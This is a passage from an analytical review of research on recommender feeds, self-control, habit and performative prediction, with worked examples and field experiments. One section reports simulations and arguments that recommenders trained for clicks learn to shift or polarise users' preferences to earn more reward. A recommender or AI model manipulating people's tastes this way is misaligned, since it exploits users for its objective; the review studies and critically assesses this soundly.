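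In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, the new recommender gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. Ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings when the platform's items were better for users than the alternatives, because it kept users away from something worse. Anwar and colleagues also used real film ratings from MovieLens, but they had to simulate the clicks, and they tested the recommender on simulated users who behaved as the researchers' model assumes, so the results show that the method works if the model is right. They say the recommender suits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than feeds like Instagram's, where recommending an item almost guarantees that the user consumes it.

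### Inferring value from return visits

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes inferring what people value from their return visits, because ratings are scarce but every platform has data on when users come back. The researchers, who work at Meta, assume that a tempting session draws people back soon but that the effect fades quickly, while a valuable session has a weaker but longer-lasting pull.

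They model visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. In their main simulations, the effect of moreishness fades at a rate of 4 and the effect of value at a rate of 1. If time is measured in days, about 98% of the return visits directly triggered by moreishness come within a day, compared with 63% of those triggered by value. The software compares what a user saw in each session with the timing of her later visits and estimates a separate set of tastes for each effect. The platform can then rank items by the tastes associated with value, the longer-lasting effect.

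Kuaishou's 2023 system rewarded any quick return, whereas in the model of Agarwal and colleagues a quick return by itself says little about value.

The researchers prove that the two effects can be separated with enough data if they fade at different rates and what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before. Feeds that adapt to a user's recent activity break the second condition. In simulations, the estimates of a user's tastes became very inaccurate when both effects faded at the same rate. One set of simulations used about a million sessions for a single user, which would take someone opening an app 20 times a day about 140 years to produce. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, but a platform would have to know which users are similar.

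All the data were synthetic, and the researchers say they did not model long-term addiction. That is a serious gap, because the method, like Kuaishou's measure, would wrongly count a lasting habit as value.

### Breaks that raise engagement

In the models so far, a platform that helps users stop loses some engagement. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, describe conditions in which it would gain engagement. They use ecologists' equations for predators and prey, with app use as the predator and interest as the prey. Use grows when interest is plentiful, but heavy use depletes interest, and use then collapses until interest recovers.

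Let *b* be the share of a user's requests that the platform answers by suggesting a break. The equations are

Growth of use = use × [β × interest × (1 − *b*) − α]

Growth of interest = interest × [γ × (1 − interest) − δ × use × (1 − *b*)]

Here β is the pull of good recommendations, α is the rate at which use declines without them, γ is the speed at which interest recovers and δ is the speed at which use depletes it. Over time, the swings in use die down and it settles at a steady level. Saig and Rosenfeld show that this level is highest when the share of breaks is 1 − 2α/β, or zero if that is negative. Breaks therefore raise engagement only if β is more than twice α, so the users who need breaks are those who respond most strongly to recommendations.

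If β is four times α and γ/δ corresponds to 100 requests a week, the user settles at 75 requests a week without breaks. The best policy answers half her requests with a break, which raises her total to 100. Saig and Rosenfeld count all 100 as engagement, but half of them lead to a break, so by their equations she watches only 50 videos a week, down from 75. A firm that earns money from adverts between videos could lose money under this policy even though its engagement figure had risen by a third.

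The researchers tested their method on simulated users whose tastes came from real film ratings, and it raised engagement by 5.98%. A much simpler rule, which suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold, raised it by 5.74%, but only because they picked the best threshold after the fact. A slightly lower threshold reduced engagement. The researchers assume that sustained engagement goes with well-being and don't measure well-being separately. The simulated users also have no self-control problem. They tire of the app, and breaks work by letting their interest recover rather than by giving a reflective self the chance to leave.

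### Heavy use as a plan

Economists explained habit-forming consumption without assuming weak self-control long before personalised feeds existed. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that addictions usually result from forward-looking choices. They call a person rational if she follows a consistent plan to get the most out of life as a whole, given her preferences, even if she cares much less about the future than the present.

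Becker and Murphy's model centres on a stock of "consumption capital", which grows with use and fades over time. A good is addictive for a person if it is habit-forming, meaning that past use raises the appeal of present use by more than it raises the full price, which includes future harm as well as money. The addiction is harmful if the stock lowers the person's future well-being or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. Becker and Murphy list television, music, work and religion among the things people get addicted to. The restorer's tutorials could be a beneficial addiction, since each one teaches her enough to get more out of the next.

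If people use feeds in this way, a recommender that lengthens sessions has probably found videos worth more of their time, and engagement is a reasonable guide to welfare. The model predicts regular and increasing use, so neither counts against this view. Unhappiness among heavy users doesn't count against it either. Becker and Murphy write that people often take up addictive goods because of stress or loss, and that they would be even unhappier without them.

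A user who plans ahead can also quit suddenly. When past and present use strongly reinforce each other, cutting down a little makes the next session less appealing, which makes further cuts attractive, so the best plan is to stop at once. Kleinberg and colleagues also predict sudden quitting, but because the feed has become too moreish to be worth opening. Deleting the app overnight is therefore consistent with both theories.

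Becker and Murphy have more trouble explaining people who say they want to stop but can't. They compare these people to single people who say they want to marry but can't, and conclude that both will change when the long-term benefits sufficiently exceed the short-term costs. That may be true of some users, but the same argument could be used to dismiss any complaint about self-control, even a well-founded one.

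### Observations that would tell the models apart

Becker and Murphy propose testing whether people plan ahead by checking if they cut back as soon as they learn that an addictive good will cost more later, since using it now would build a habit that will be more expensive to keep up. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, looked at cigarette taxes that American states had enacted but not yet begun to collect, and found that smoking fell after the announcement. This is good evidence that smokers look ahead. But Gruber and Koszegi also show that people with inconsistent preferences would respond the same way, since someone can foresee her future use and still give in to temptation today. They estimate that the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher if smokers' preferences are inconsistent.

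People may also differ in how far they look ahead. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than older and more educated ones. If feed users differed in the same way, a single model would not fit them all.

A better test compares three amounts of time: how long a person wants to spend on an app, how long she expects to spend and how long she then spends. For a consistent planner, the three should match on average. A user who knows she has weak self-control, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, correctly expects a long session but wants a shorter one. A user who is unaware of her weakness underestimates how long she will spend. Asking only for a forecast would miss the first user's self-control problem, because her forecast is accurate. Field estimates of self-control problems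 draw on comparisons like these.

Users' willingness to accept limits is also evidence about their self-control. Someone who expects to be tempted may pay for a lock that only prevents her from opening an app later, while someone who reliably sticks to her plans gains nothing from it. A lack of demand for locks is only weak evidence of self-control, because people who don't foresee the temptation won't want them either. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms watch whether more users turn on break reminders as engagement rises.

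A very brief pause should barely affect someone who is following a plan. If many people leave when shown a pause they could dismiss with one tap, impulse was probably keeping some of them there. To rule out the possibility that they left because the pause irritated them, researchers would also need to ask whether they were glad to have left.

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions eventually become less satisfying if moreishness exceeds span, and more satisfying if the reverse is true. A platform could check this by surveying users after sessions of different lengths. It could also use its existing data to see whether a change that lengthens sessions reduces the number of people who visit, which would suggest that the content has become more moreish and less valuable.

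The models can't supply these measurements, and simulating a model doesn't test whether people follow its rules. Most of the models also assume that users' tastes stay fixed when the platform changes its recommendations, which leaves out the feedback that the theory of performative prediction addresses. Even complete data wouldn't settle whose preferences should count. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the preferences of the reflective system should.

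## When predictions change the behaviour they predict

A recommender's prediction of what someone will watch affects what they watch. If a model predicts that the bicycle restorer will watch a video about wheel bearings, the software moves the video up her feed, which makes her more likely to watch it. If the model had predicted that she would skip the video, she might never have seen it, and the platform's logs would not show that she had missed something she would have liked.

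Long before recommenders existed, economists worried about forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one forecast will come true even though publishing it changes the outcome, provided that the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1 and a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Under these conditions, a graph of outcome against forecast is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal.

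Recommendations tend to be self-fulfilling, whereas a traffic app's report of an empty road soon becomes wrong because drivers who see it fill the road. In both cases the effect grows with the number of people who rely on the forecast, so it matters especially for the largest feeds.

### Stable models and optimal models

Performative prediction is prediction in which acting on the forecast changes the outcomes being forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave it a mathematical form. Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up with a fixed probability. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce once a model with those settings is in use. The performative risk is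 the model's average error on the data it brings about:

Performative risk of θ = expected loss of θ on data from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a firm can reduce this risk in two ways. It can fit the model better to people's present behaviour, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or it can move people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which they call steering.

Platforms deal with changing behaviour by retraining their models on fresh logs. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model, because it is already the best one for the data it produced. A model is optimal if no other has a lower performative risk, which is the expected error on the data the model itself produces. A stable model may not be optimal, since another model might have produced data that were easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data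 a platform collects never give it a reason to change the model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how far the distribution of data moves when θ changes by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so when γ is high, the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from its best setting. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. When the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

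When it fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. A traffic app with that much influence over drivers would keep switching everyone between two roads.

### A forecast that doubles the viewing

Suppose a single number θ is both the forecast probability that the restorer will watch a certain video and the video's prominence in her feed, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Her chance of watching is

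P(watch) = 0.2 + 0.5θ

When a video is ranked at the bottom, a user watches it one time in five. The platform therefore sets its forecast to 0.2 and moves the video up. The next batch of data shows her watching it more often, so the platform raises its forecast again.

| Round | Forecast and prominence θ | Chance that she watches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
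| Eventually | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.4. If the platform measures error as the squared difference between forecast and outcome, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges whenever ε is below 1. Here ε is 0.5.

The final forecast matches the logs. But the restorer now watches the video twice as often as she did when it was at the bottom of her feed, because its position has changed, even though her tastes haven't. A recommender's accuracy can therefore overstate how well it captures its users' tastes, since it caused some of the behaviour it correctly predicts.

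The stable forecast also isn't the optimal one. The expected squared error is

(0.2 + 0.5θ)(1 − θ)² + (0.8 − 0.5θ)θ² = 0.2 + 0.1θ

At the stable forecast of 0.4, the error is 0.24. An engineer who accounted for the forecast's influence would minimise the error by setting θ to 0, which brings it down to 0.2. She still watches one time in five, and the forecast is wrong each time. The error is lower because a forecast of 0 buries the video, and someone who watches one time in five is easier to predict than someone who watches two times in five.

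Steering can also push viewing up. If her chance of watching is 0.5 + 0.2θ, retraining settles at 0.625, but the error is lowest at a forecast of about 0.667. (This is one side of a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues.) The optimal forecast now overstates her chance of watching, because a higher forecast makes her more likely to watch and so easier to predict. In both cases the engineer would reduce the error by pushing her towards always watching or never watching, whichever she was already nearer.

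The difference between the stable and optimal models shrinks as the forecast has less influence on whether the user watches. If the chance of watching were 0.2 + 0.05θ, retraining would settle at about 0.21, and the optimum would be about 0.19.

### What repeated retraining amplifies

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses watch time as an example, with the same linear form. Actual watch time is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the model, which might represent the video's quality, and the predicted watch time multiplied by a feedback strength. If that strength is the same for every video and below 1, retraining multiplies every video's independent part by the same factor. Two videos that start at 0.2 and 0.1 in the restorer's feed, each with a feedback strength of 0.5, end at 0.4 and 0.2, so retraining exaggerates how much people watch but keeps the videos in the right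 order.

Hardt proves that this can hold even when the model's influence is much stronger than the independent part. With a feedback strength above 1, plain retraining would make the forecasts grow without limit. Engineers can prevent this by adding a penalty for large forecasts, which then settle at values proportional to the independent part. The forecasts no longer match watch times, but they still rank the videos correctly.

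This is fairly reassuring about the order of items, with two reservations. First, "quality" here can be anything that makes people watch regardless of what the model predicts, including the moreishness that Kleinberg and colleagues model. Second, feedback can be stronger for some videos than for others, a case Hardt also works out. Suppose a repair tutorial starts at 0.2 with a feedback strength of 0.5, and a crash clip starts at 0.15 with a strength of 0.7. Retraining takes the tutorial to 0.4 and the clip to 0.5, so the clip overtakes it. This could happen with videos that people seldom look for but can't resist when they appear. Whether tempting videos respond more strongly to prominence is an empirical question.

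A platform could in principle measure its own influence. In the first example, the forecast rose by 0.1 and then by 0.05. Dividing the second change by the first gives the feedback strength, 0.5, which the platform could use to work back to the original 0.2. But the calculation can fail if the restorer's interests change between the two rounds, as they might if she finishes the bicycle.

Randomising what people see is more dependable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an experiment in which a browser extension rearranged search results. Consistently moving the top result down reduced its traffic by as much as 66%. Position may matter even more in feeds that play one video at a time, since users can't watch a video they are never shown.

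### Does maximising clicks make people predictable?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a stronger claim about recommenders in his book *Human Compatible*. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post, quotes the passage. Russell writes that the best solution for an algorithm built to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like, because predictable people are easier to supply with things they will click on. He repeated the argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures. Computing's *Social media* quotes him as saying that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximise its own reward.

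The worked example supports part of this. A system that minimises its prediction error and takes account of its own influence does gain from making people predictable. But maximising clicks is a different objective, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but of little use to an advertiser. Under the first formula, a platform that wanted as many views as possible would put the video at the very top, where the restorer watches it 70% of the time. The lowest squared error any forecast could achieve there is 0.21, compared with 0.16 at the bottom. Ordinary retraining, which took her from 0.2 to 0.4, also made her harder to predict.

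Russell's argument works better when the system chooses among topics and can change what people like. Suppose the restorer clicks on half of the cycling videos and half of the cookery videos she sees, so thirty recommendations bring 15 clicks. Suppose also that seeing ten dry videos about racing bicycles, of which she clicks on only 30%, would turn her into an enthusiast who clicks on 90% of cycling videos. Showing her those ten and then twenty ordinary cycling videos would bring 3 + 18 = 21 clicks, so a system that maximised clicks over all thirty recommendations would choose this plan.

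A system that scores each video by its immediate appeal would choose a video with a 50% chance of a click over one with a 30% chance, even if the second would bring more clicks later by changing the user's tastes. It might still change her tastes by accident, if the videos that got the most immediate clicks also made her more of an enthusiast. So evidence that users' tastes had become narrower or more extreme would not show that training had favoured the change because it brought in later clicks. Kuaishou's 2023 system was rewarded for early return visits, so changing users' tastes could have increased its reward, but Cai and colleagues measured users' visits but not their tastes.

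Several groups have studied this incentive in simulations. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (2020) simulated a recommender whose users changed their interests in response to what they saw. When the researchers added an outer loop of training, which copied the most successful versions of the model and varied their settings, the users' interests drifted faster and further. Platforms do something similar when they run months of A/B tests and keep the winner. This could favour models that change people's tastes, even if each model is trained only to predict the next click.

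Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh simulated a political news recommender trained by reinforcement learning. It learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations, and then got more clicks by catering to the views it had produced. To detect and limit such effects, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2022) estimated how users' preferences would develop under a given recommender and penalised recommenders that pushed preferences away from a safer course. According to a summary by CITRIS, a University of California research institute, firms could use the method to choose algorithms that more closely follow how users' preferences naturally develop. Firms would then have to decide what counts as natural for someone who has used feeds since childhood.

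In these simulations, the researchers wrote the rules for how recommendations changed people. The results show that an incentive to shift preferences can exist and that training can find ways to exploit it. They don't show that any deployed recommender has shifted its users' preferences to make clicks easier to get. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to recommenders with short or long horizons and measuring their tastes before and after. The measurements would have to be taken outside the feed, because clicks inside it also depend on what the recommender shows.

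### A sleep reminder that raised night use

A field experiment provides some evidence on feedback among real users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Each day, the platform's average user receives about 400 videos, watches about 120 for at least five seconds and spends about 1.8 hours in the app.

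Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips for a randomly chosen 10% of its users between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost made a clip more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it. The platform switched the boost off for each user once a clip had appeared, so nobody saw more than one boosted clip.

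Luo and colleagues sampled 100,000 users each from the treatment and control groups, all active on the first day. In the treatment group, 18.5% received at least one reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. These are intent-to-treat effects, so they include the 81.5% of the treatment group who never received a reminder.

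The researchers then followed both groups for eight more weeks. Their weekly analysis gives slightly different figures for the campaign itself:

| Week | Effect on total use | Effect on night use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +2.07% | +13.82% |
| Week 1 | +0.86% | +6.93% |
| Week 4 | +0.94% | +4.95% |
| Week 8 | Not statistically significant | +3.60% |

The effect on night use is clear in every week, but the effect on total use is weaker. In some of the weeks after the campaign it was significant only by a lenient standard, and in the last two it was not significant even by that standard.

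Luo and colleagues also estimate the effect on people who received a reminder because of the boost, by comparing the difference in use with the difference in exposure. For these people, night use rose by about 93% and total use by 13.5% during the campaign. This assumes that being in the treatment group affected people only through the clips. The estimate is surprisingly large for a single short video, which is the main reason to look for an explanation beyond the clip.

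The campaign may have worked as intended for a few people. Among users who hadn't opened the app at night in the week before, night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though this result was only borderline significant.

### Did the recommender learn from the reminders?

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from people's responses. They argue that before the campaign, it underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It therefore showed those users few of them and collected too little evidence to correct its estimate. This is the echo chamber that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe. The boost forced the system to show videos it would not otherwise have chosen, people responded, and the system adjusted their feeds.

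Their model measures how well a feed matches a user as 1 minus the squared difference between her taste for a category and the category's share of the feed. If her taste is 0.9 and the share is 0.5, the match is 0.84. If new evidence leads the platform to raise the share to 0.85, the match rises to 0.9975 and she watches more. But changing the policy has a cost, so the platform changes it only if its estimate of her taste moves far enough. Routine data might never move the estimate that far, but her responses to boosted clips could.

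The contents of the feeds changed in a way that fits this account. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, relative to the control group's share. Anime's share was 2.5% higher and books' was 2.4% lower. During the campaign, the changes were larger for categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds beforehand. The changes were small, with games rising from about 3.9% of the feed to about 4.1%, and celebrity entertainment's 2% share growing by only 0.6% in relative terms.

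The evidence was weaker for another of the model's predictions, that the recommender would have the most to learn about people who were already getting a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimated increase in such videos was largest for these people, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

The clips may instead have worked as advertising. Seeing a favourite actor might have reminded people how much they enjoyed celebrity videos and similar entertainment, so that they wanted more whether or not the recommender had learned anything. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated what the system recommended from how often people watched what it recommended. If the clips had worked as advertising, people should have become especially likely to watch recommendations in categories related to celebrities. They became more likely to watch recommendations in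 almost every category, and the increases had no clear relation to celebrities. Use of live streams, which the boosted feed didn't include, hardly changed, which counts against the idea that people came to like the app more in general.

Given these results, narrow advertising is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a broader version of this explanation, in which the clips made people more willing to watch short videos of any kind.

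Night use itself could also explain some of the change in the feeds. The platform's ranking depends on the time of day, and people may want different videos at 2 a.m. than at noon. If the clips kept people up for any reason, their daily mix of recommendations would shift towards whatever the system shows at night, even if it had learned nothing new about them. Habit formation could then explain why the effect lasted. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns and wouldn't reshape the feed across 38 categories, but a habit of using the app at a different hour might reshape it. A stronger test would exclude the responses to the reminders from the training data for a randomly chosen half of the treated users. If the recommender's learning caused the effect, it should mostly disappear for those users.

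The randomised experiment also assumes that treating one person doesn't affect another, but the recommender trains on everyone's data. If treated users' responses made celebrity videos rank higher for the controls too, the controls would have moved in the same direction and the experiment would understate the effect. Luo and colleagues expect this interference to be small, because only a tenth of users were treated and each person's feed depends mainly on their own history. They treat their estimates as lower bounds, which is reasonable if the spillovers went in that direction.

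Despite these doubts, the experiment is good evidence that a tiny change to a feed can raise use for weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about stopping cues. Although the reminders asked people to stop, they were also short, appealing videos by famous people, and the next video was still one swipe away. A bored viewer at 2 a.m. might have stayed because of a popular comedian's clip. To isolate the effect of the message, the platform would have needed a third group that saw the same celebrities talking about something else. Pop-ups and enforced pauses test stopping cues more directly, because they interrupt the feed without adding anything attractive.

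Luo and colleagues describe the later feeds as better matched to users, and they note that the effect on welfare remains unknown.

### Telling TikTok to show less

In the Chinese experiment the platform intervened in the feed, but users can also try to change their own feeds by skipping videos or telling the app they aren't interested. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how well this works on TikTok with automated accounts that ran the mobile app. They ran the experiment five times for each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting).

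In every run, an account first searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The researchers copied this viewing history to four new accounts by replaying the network traffic the app had sent to TikTok. For the next 200 videos, two of the copies skipped everything. The other two watched videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested", an option users can reach only through the share menu or by pressing and holding on the video. For the final 200 videos, one account from each pair went back to watching the topic while the other continued as before.

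In a preliminary test on cooking, skipping videos and marking them "Not Interested" both reduced the topic's share of the feed. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested", which was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account with no history. In the main experiment, "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs and about equally well in the other five.

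Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the account that resumed watching the topic received significantly more of it than its twin.

| Topic | Share of feed after showing interest | Share with no interest shown | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

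Overall, renewed watching brought the topic back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not Interested". "Not Interested" therefore lasted better, but it didn't reliably outweigh a change in behaviour. This could matter a great deal for someone with a self-control problem. If the restorer marks crash clips "Not Interested" in the morning but watches a few at midnight, the recommender may treat the lapse as renewed interest and send her more.

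The audit doesn't show how long a signal lasts if the user doesn't contradict it. Every account that stopped signalling also started watching the topic again, and a feed that ignored this would be unresponsive to people who had really changed their minds. The accounts also behaved more consistently than people do. They marked every video on the topic that the researchers' software recognised, and they never took up a new interest that could have replaced the old one. Kaplan and colleagues accept that real users may find the button less effective. A drop from 30.5% to 4.75% is a large improvement, but someone trying to give up gambling who still sees about one betting video in every twenty may reasonably feel that TikTok has ignored the request.

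## Measuring how far use exceeds what people planned

In 2020, researchers asked 1,933 American adults about their smartphones, and more than half said they used their phones too much. Such answers are hard to interpret, because people give up nothing by complaining and some may think they are supposed to complain. People's choices are better evidence, especially when they have to give something up to make them.

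Two studies have used people's choices to estimate how far their use exceeds their plans. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) restate the results of an experiment they ran in 2020 and published in 2022, and draw policy conclusions from it. *Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) analyses purchases on an app that sells drama in one-minute episodes.

### Paying people to cut down

Allcott and colleagues recruited participants with adverts on Facebook and Instagram that gave no hint of the research question. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

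A randomly chosen group received the Bonus, a payment of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. People respond to money, so this drop is weak evidence about self-control. But the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and for 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This lasting difference is good evidence of habit formation, although some people may instead have learned that they didn't miss the apps.

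The researchers announced the Bonus three weeks before it began so they could also run Becker and Murphy's test of whether people cut back as soon as they hear of a future cost. According to the original working paper, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott et al., 2021), participants cut back by only 11% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of habit, and possibly not at all. Yet they accurately forecast the Bonus's lasting effect. They seem to have known that their use was habit-forming and mostly ignored it when deciding whether to pick up their phones.

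### Letting people limit themselves

The researchers tested self-control with a second treatment, the Limit, which they assigned at random and independently of the Bonus. It let people use Phone Dashboard to set a daily time limit for each app. A limit took effect the next day, so people chose it before they were tempted to keep using the app. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could extend the limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all.

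In the group, 89% set a limit, although they earned nothing by doing so. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes the people who set no limits. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the tool, which suggests that many expected to be tempted.

The control group underestimated its future use by only 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%, so most people seem to have expected to overuse the apps and did so anyway.

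### From 22 minutes to 48

The researchers combined the two treatments in an economic model that includes both temptation and a habit stock, which works like Becker and Murphy's consumption capital:

Next period's habit stock = ρ × (present habit stock + present use)

A period lasts three weeks, and ρ is the share of the stock that carries over to the next. The researchers assume that the Limit removed all temptation, so temptation adds 22 minutes a day before habit has any effect. The Bonus results show how much habit adds.

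A rough version of the calculation shows how this works. Cutting use by 56 minutes a day lowered it by 19 minutes in the next period, or 0.34 minutes for each minute cut. The 12-minute reduction in the period after that came partly from the 56-minute cut and partly from the 19-minute one, and working backwards gives a ρ of about 0.29. If someone cuts down permanently, these effects build up until habit removes another 0.34/(1 − 0.29), or 0.48 minutes, for each minute cut. That further reduction weakens the habit again, and so on:

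22 × (1 + 0.48 + 0.48² + …) = 22/(1 − 0.48) ≈ 42 minutes a day

The full model, which fits more of the results at once, gives 47.5 minutes a day. The finding that self-control problems account for 31% of use comes from this estimate.

Only the 22 minutes come directly from the experiment. The rest is a prediction about what would happen once habits had fully adjusted, and the Limit results don't clearly support it. If habit amplifies a cut, the Limit's effect should have been about a third larger in the second period, by the rough calculation. But Allcott and colleagues report that the effect was stable. People may have relaxed their limits as their habits weakened, or habit may amplify cuts less than the Bonus results suggest.

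Other assumptions could bias the estimate in either direction. People who could override their limits probably still gave in to some temptation, which would make 22 minutes too low. The estimate could also be too high, because the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and because participants knew they were in an experiment and some may have cut down to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues say that offering the tool without this guidance would probably have had a smaller effect. Most phones already have such tools, but few people use them.

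The effect also varies widely between people. In the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 60 minutes for 32%, including 13% for whom they add more than 100 minutes. A rule that cut everyone's use by the average of 48 minutes would therefore take time from many people with almost no problem and leave others with more than an hour of unwanted use. Allcott and colleagues prefer measures that let people choose how much help they need, such as regular prompts to set a limit, or default limits they can change or turn off.

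Excess use need not be very harmful. In the model, self-control problems cost each person $4.62 over three weeks. Forty-eight excess minutes a day is about 17 hours over that period, so each excess hour costs the user about 27 cents. By this estimate, most of that time is only slightly worse than what people would have done instead. The Bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, but had no statistically significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. The researchers point out that people can overuse an app and still gain a lot from it.

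The experiment took place at the start of the pandemic, included no one under 18 and didn't track TikTok. Short videos have since spread to most large platforms. If they are more tempting than the posts of 2020, the 31% figure is too low for today's feeds, but the experiment can't show whether they are. The participants weren't representative of American adults, though the estimate rises when the researchers adjust for demographic differences.

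### A drama sold eight minutes at a time

Renjie Bao, an economist at Princeton, found a way to infer plans without running an experiment. The app in Bao's study had one very popular series, with 80 episodes of about a minute each. The first nine were free. To continue, most viewers bought tokens, which took a few seconds. Bao's 2026 version of *Just One More Clip* gives the average size of each pack and its share of purchases:

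| Price | Episodes covered | Price per episode | Share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.99 | 8 | 62 cents | 34% |
| $9.99 | 17 | 57 cents | 36% |
| $19.99 | 38 | 53 cents | 20% |
| $29.99 | 82 | 37 cents | 11% |

Anyone who expects to finish the series should buy the largest pack, because finishing it with the smallest packs takes nine of them and costs $44.91. A viewer who buys the smallest pack therefore seems to expect to stop after about eight episodes. But one viewer in the data kept buying it and finished the series in a single night.

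Bao used each viewer's first purchase to estimate how much she planned to watch. By this measure, paying viewers planned to watch for an average of 28 minutes and watched for 51, or 82% longer. They also spent an average of $5.51 more than if they had bought the cheapest packs for the episodes they watched. Of those who bought a $4.99 pack between episodes 10 and 70, only 31% stopped when it ran out.

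These figures describe fewer than a quarter of the 11,512 American viewers in the sample, because the rest never paid. Bao also removed many viewers before the analysis, including everyone who watched the episodes out of order. Bao suggests that those viewers may be more erratic, in which case leaving them out would understate the problem, but this is a guess.

### Why a one-minute clip is hard to refuse

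Bao explains the gap with a model in which temptation lasts for a limited time. A viewer's impression of a video depends on its true value per minute, compared with whatever else she could be doing, and on an extra pull that affects only the next few minutes:

Apparent value = length × true value per minute + tempting minutes × temptation per minute

The number of tempting minutes is the length of the video or the duration of the temptation, whichever is shorter.

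Suppose the bicycle restorer is watching crash clips when she should be asleep. Each minute has a true value of −1 to her, and the temptation adds 3 per minute for the next two minutes.

| Length of video | True value | Added by temptation | Apparent value | Does she start it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | −1 | +3 | +2 | Yes |
| 5 minutes | −5 | +6 | +1 | Yes |
| 7 minutes | −7 | +6 | −1 | No |
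| 12 minutes | −12 | +6 | −6 | No |

With one-minute clips, she plans to watch two and go to bed, because the third falls outside the two tempting minutes and looks worth −1. But after the first clip, the two tempting minutes cover the second and third clips, so the third now looks worth +2. The same thing happens after every clip. After an hour she has lost 60 units of value, though she always expected to stop within two minutes. If the app offered only 12-minute videos, she would go straight to bed.

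In Bao's model, a stopping point helps only if it lasts long enough for some of the temptation to pass. The restorer can reconsider after every clip, but this doesn't help her because she is fully tempted each time. The model therefore doesn't contradict the experiments by Cheema and Soman, in which smaller portions of chocolate helped people trying to hold back by giving them more occasions to reconsider.

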